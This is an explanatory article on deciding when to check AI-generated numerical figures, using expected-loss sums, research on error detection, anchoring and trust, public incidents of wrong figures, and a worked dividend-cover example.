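A detector can rank figures by how suspect they are, but someone still has to decide how many to check. That depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm an error would do.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a figure has a probability p of being wrong, an error would cost L, and a check that always finds the error costs c. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L, so the check is worth making when:

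p × L > c

Suppose an investment firm is about to quote a figure to a client. The figure has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, an error would cost £50,000 in compensation, and an analyst can check the figure for £20. The expected loss without a check is 0.02 × £50,000 = £1,000, fifty times the cost of the check. Skipping the check would make sense only if the chance of an error were below £20 ÷ £50,000, or 1 in 2,500.

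L is the loss that the check could prevent. If the firm would notice the mistake the next morning and could correct it with an email, L is small, no matter how important the client is.

The probability of error used should be the one for the kind of figure being checked. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra gave the right digits with the wrong meaning in 0.7 per cent of figures from financial statements, but in 17.3 per cent of figures on fund managers' shareholdings. A £20 check for this error is therefore worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about £2,900 for the first kind of figure, or about £120 for the second.

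Few checks find every error. If a check finds a share d of them, the condition becomes d × p × L > c. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. If those rates applied to the client's figure, the check would be worth £710 with the best system and £300 with the worst. All the systems together found 93 errors, so a second, different reviewer may be worth paying for. The seven errors every system missed were all deletions from the papers. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which add to c because someone has to investigate each one.

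An AI reviewer can also find an error and misjudge its consequences. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), an AI analyser blamed a single choice by a research agent for every failed check on the earnings of the casino company Caesars. But another run of the agent had made the recommended choice and still failed all eight checks.

Having a person check a draft can be cheap and effective. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human checks reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which costs £6 at £80 an hour. These results cover whole notes, so they may not hold for figures alone.

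### Forty figures in one report

A low error rate per figure can still mean a high one per report. If a report has 40 figures, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33

To bring that down to 5 per cent, the firm would need an error rate of about 1 in 780 per figure.

The calculation changes when errors share a cause. Suppose the 40 figures come from four tables of ten, and the only possible mistake is to misread the unit at the top of a table. Each figure still has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but the chance of any error in the report falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent. If there is an error, at least ten figures are wrong.

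| Cause of the errors | Chance of at least one error (%) | Average number of errors in a report that has any |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cause for each figure | 33 | 1.2 |
| One cause for each table of ten | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| One cause for all 40 figures | 1 | 40 |

Every row averages 0.4 errors per report. If a single wrong figure would discredit the report, shared causes are less of a problem than independent ones, because fewer reports contain an error. But if the figures are combined into one total, forty errors in the same direction could be much worse than one. Shared causes also make checking faster, since one check of the unit covers ten figures.

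Figures from two people who seem independent can also share a cause. In *The Damages Expert's New Blind Spot?*, Balisagar (2026) worries that experts on opposite sides of a lawsuit may come to rely on the same model. If they did, their agreement on a company's value would be weaker evidence than it looks. This is a commentator's warning about independence in general rather than about a particular false figure.

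### When a rough figure is enough

A reader can check whether an error in a figure matters by writing down the decision, finding the value at which it would change, and seeing whether that value lies in the plausible range. If it doesn't, a more precise figure won't change the decision.

An investor who only considers companies with revenue above £100 million doesn't need to know whether Marrowby's is £412 million or £386 million. Suppose the investor would also reject any company that sells more than half its output to one supermarket. The model's range for the customer share, 15 to 45 per cent, is entirely below that limit, but the range after conformal adjustment, 6 to 54 per cent, extends above it. Since models' ranges are usually too narrow, the investor should use the wider one.

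A figure's distance from the decision threshold matters more than the size of its error. In the Caesars case, three runs of the agent used three different starting values for the same figure. They were off by 0.6 to 2.1 per cent, so all three failed a test that allowed an error of 0.5 per cent. A lender could still have used any of them if its limit was 10 per cent away, but not if it was 1 per cent away.

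The test works only if the range describes the right quantity. A figure for the wrong company, or in thousands instead of millions, can lie far outside any range the model gives, so the item and unit need checking first.

### Whether experts notice invented figures

Expertise helps less than one might expect. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers asked questions about papers they had written, and Mixtral, an old open model, answered from the papers' text. The experts first commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist of error types.

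Without prompting, eight of the ten noticed wrong details, such as incorrect values or terms, but only one pointed out invented numerical data. The checklist helped eight of them find invented details in citations, but none pointed out invented numerical data when using it. The study does not count how many answers contained invented figures, so one in ten is not a detection rate.

Errors that contradict an experiment's records are harder still to find. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a test in which reviewers had an hour to find planted errors that misrepresented the results in a research paper about the system's work. Four reviewers who had the paper and the code found one error in total. Four others, who could also question an AI auditor connected to the full records, found an average of 3.5 each. The unaided reviewers plainly struggled, although eight people are too few for a precise comparison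 and the developers were testing their own tool.

### How precision and stated uncertainty affect trust

It seems to be an open question whether people trust "14.2 pence" from a model more than "about 14 pence". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* points out that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread uncertainty when it is stated numerically.

In an experiment with about 200 people in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Still, the AI's certainty affected their confidence more than the correctness of its advice did (a partial eta squared of 0.12 against 0.03).

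Showing where a model is unsure can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in a large experiment that marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

Vague caution is not much better. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedged wording led people to accept fewer answers but didn't improve their accuracy. Wording helps when it matches the model's confidence in each answer, which the same caution on every answer can't do.

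People also reject correct answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants were much more likely to disagree with a chatbot's correct answer if they thought the question was hard for it.

### Whether model figures act as anchors

An anchor is a number that pulls people's own estimates towards it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured this pull in a forecasting game with 69 participants from a university course. Players forecast a quantity, such as the number of applications for a city grant, then saw a recommendation and could revise their forecast. With advice from a company's AI system, the revised forecasts fitted this formula best:

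final forecast = 0.35 × first forecast + 0.65 × recommendation

Someone who first guessed 400 and then saw 500 would end at 465. The weight was 0.55 for both a personal AI assistant and a human expert, but the uncertainty around all three weights was wide. Another averaging method gave a slightly higher weight for the human expert, so the game gives no good evidence that people defer more to a number because it comes from an AI. The researchers had set all the recommendations in advance.

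Moving towards the advice mostly helped the players, whose average error in these rounds fell from 69.4 to 45.6 after they saw it. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) argues that moving towards useful advice shouldn't count as a bias. In one experiment it examines, researchers told participants that an AI was 85 per cent accurate when it was about 60 per cent accurate, then blamed anchoring when participants followed its wrong recommendations. It was reasonable for participants to believe the stated accuracy. Steps that made people follow fewer wrong recommendations also made them follow fewer right ones.

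A badly wrong number is dangerous when the reader can't tell it's wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written cases of possible breast cancer. Each case included the AI's estimate of the risk of malignancy, as a percentage. In some versions, the researchers had changed this estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points.

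| Trainees | Right next step with a sound figure (%) | Right next step with a misleading figure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| Advanced | 90.7 | 89.3 |

Early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant cases fell from 92 to 48 per cent. The AI's percentage came with a written interpretation, so the number alone may not explain the fall. Every group used AI, so the study can't show whether a sound figure helped.

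Experience does not always protect people from trusting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent even among the very experienced radiologists. The suggestions were categories instead of percentages, and the first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

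Ordinary practice may be less worrying. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment looked no different from those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence that doctors don't copy the assessment wholesale, but the trial did not test what happens when the assessment is wrong.

Given these results, a reader or reviewer can take the easy precaution of writing down an estimate before seeing the model's figure. A large gap between the two is a reason to check the figure.

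### Wrong figures that reached the public

In 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency used an AI tool to pick out inessential contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported that the tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool flagged over 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It is unclear how many contracts the department cancelled because of a false value.

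ProPublica also obtained the code. Experts who examined it found that it relied on older, general-purpose models and did not analyse the contracts' full text. The repeated $34 million suggests a shared cause. Sorting the contracts by value in a spreadsheet would have shown about 1,100 identical amounts in a row.

Patients have received misleading figures too. In January 2026 Google removed its AI summaries for searches about the normal range of liver blood tests, after an investigation by the *Guardian*. According to Gizmodo, the summaries gave many numbers but did not account for a patient's sex, ethnicity or nationality. A range that is correct for one group can be wrong for a reader outside it. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* notes that such guidance could falsely reassure people, though the reports do not describe any injured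 patient.

A figure can cause trouble in court if nobody can reconstruct it. In Matter of Weber, a New York estate case from 2024, an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not recall what he had asked it. The court ran a similar calculation in Copilot on three computers and got three different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000. The differences were small, but the court couldn't repeat the expert's check without his original question.

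Surveys suggest that such errors are common, but they measure what respondents believe happened. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports on a survey that Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, conducted among its own users. In that survey, 62 per cent of respondents thought an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, and many of them chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". Only about a sixth to a third of respondents, depending on how one reads the percentages, seem to have known of an actual error.

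### What financial firms have to do

Finance regulators largely apply their existing rules to figures from models. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms' communications with clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, bans false or misleading claims to the public and requires firms to supervise their staff's work. In 2024 it reminded its members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. So a firm can't excuse a false figure by saying that a model supplied it. Guidance changes often, so a firm should check its regulator's current version.

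*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) cites NIST's voluntary risk framework and the European Union's AI Act, which are both more general. The Act imposes duties according to risk, and its high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. An analyst's estimate of Marrowby's dividend would probably not count as high-risk.

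Ahuja, who works in investment banking, also proposes a practical standard: "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human". A reviewer should be able to trace each claim to a passage, reconcile each derived number with its inputs, and reproduce the steps that led to the output. On Ahuja's scale of 0 to 5, a score of 4 means the output still needs minor edits or spot-checks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 4.30 and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.09. Other models did the scoring, so these averages are a rough guide.

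### Relying on models or restricting them

The best argument for relying on models is that people make mistakes too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians reviewed summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by clinicians. Some of the experts who set the theoretical physics problems also made errors. People also make poor use of good advice. Collins cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

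The case for restriction depends on the kind of errors that remain. In *NumTrace*, figures with the right digits and the wrong meaning made up 67.5 to 81.8 per cent of each agent's failures. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets and sorted the causes of wrong results. For Claude and GPT agents, 85 per cent of the faulty attempts came from misreading the task or poor professional judgement, and 13 per cent from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For weaker agents, the shares were 52 and 47 per cent. Recalculation would therefore catch a smaller share of the better models' errors. One model can also repeat a mistake across a thousand contracts, and the radiology results suggest that a reviewer who has already seen the model's wrong answer may accept it.

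Both arguments fit into one sum. Suppose an analyst charges £30 for a figure and is wrong 1 per cent of the time, while a model costs £1 and is wrong 2 per cent of the time. A check costs £20 and finds 90 per cent of errors. These rates are invented for illustration. The total is the price of the work plus the expected loss from the errors left in it:

| Who produces the figure | Total if an error costs £1,000 | Total if an error costs £50,000 |
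|---|---|---|
| Analyst, no check | £40 | £530 |
| Analyst, with a check | £51 | £100 |
| Model, no check | £21 | £1,001 |
| Model, with a check | £23 | £121 |

The unchecked model is cheapest when little is at stake. When much is at stake, whether the figure is checked matters far more than who produced it, and the model becomes the cheaper producer once its error rate falls below about 1.6 per cent. It therefore seems sensible to use models widely but restrict how unchecked figures are used. A model can draft a valuation or suggest a dose, but someone should verify the inputs before anyone transfers money or gives a patient the drug.

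### One figure from request to decision

Suppose the investor wants to put £50,000 into Marrowby for its dividends. Dividend cover, which is earnings per share divided by dividend per share, shows how easily a company can afford its payments. The investor decides to buy only if next year's cover will probably be at least 1.5, writes down a guess of 1.6, and then asks the model:

> Calculate Marrowby's dividend cover for 2025 and forecast it for 2026. For each input, give the value, unit, period and page, and copy out the complete line and column heading. State the formula and do the calculation in code. Give the forecast as a median and a 90 per cent range.

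The model takes 2025 earnings of 27.0 pence and a dividend of 13.5 pence from the annual report, so cover is 2.0. For 2026 it forecasts earnings of 28.4 pence, with a range of 25.6 to 31.2, and a dividend of 14.2 pence. Cover is again 2.0, with a range of 1.8 to 2.2. Even if that range were twice as wide, from 1.6 to 2.4, cover would stay above 1.5, so a more precise forecast would not change the choice.

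The inputs could still be wrong. The investor puts the chance of a serious error at 5 per cent and the likely loss from it at £5,000. The expected loss is therefore £250, which is more than the £80 an accountant would charge to check the figure.

The accountant works from the annual report before looking at the model's answer. The report does give the 27.0 pence, but labels it "adjusted earnings per share". The company has excluded 8.1 pence of restructuring costs as exceptional, although its notes show similar costs in each of the past four years. Including them gives earnings of 18.9 pence and cover of 1.4. The model quoted the report accurately and divided correctly.

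If the same costs recur in 2026, forecast earnings fall to 20.3 pence and cover to 1.4, with a range of 1.2 to 1.6. The investor keeps this record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | Buy if 2026 dividend cover will probably be at least 1.5 |
| Estimate before asking | 1.6 |
| Model | Name, version and date, with the conversation saved |
| Provenance | 2025 annual report, page 88: adjusted earnings 27.0 pence, basic earnings 18.9 pence; page 91: dividend 13.5 pence |
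| Forecast inputs | Model's estimates: adjusted earnings 28.4 pence, dividend 14.2 pence |
| Calculation | (28.4 − 8.1) ÷ 14.2 = 1.4 |
| Range | 1.2 to 1.6, probably too narrow; holds the dividend at 14.2 pence |
| Reviewer | Accountant's name and date; worked from the report before seeing the model's answer |
| Correction | Deducted recurring restructuring costs; cover fell from 2.0 to 1.4 |
| Decision | Don't buy now; look again after the half-year results |

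The range now includes values on both sides of 1.5, so new information could change the choice. If the half-year results give good reason to think that the restructuring costs have ended, the investor can remove the 8.1 pence from the calculation. Cover would return to 2.0, and the investor would buy.
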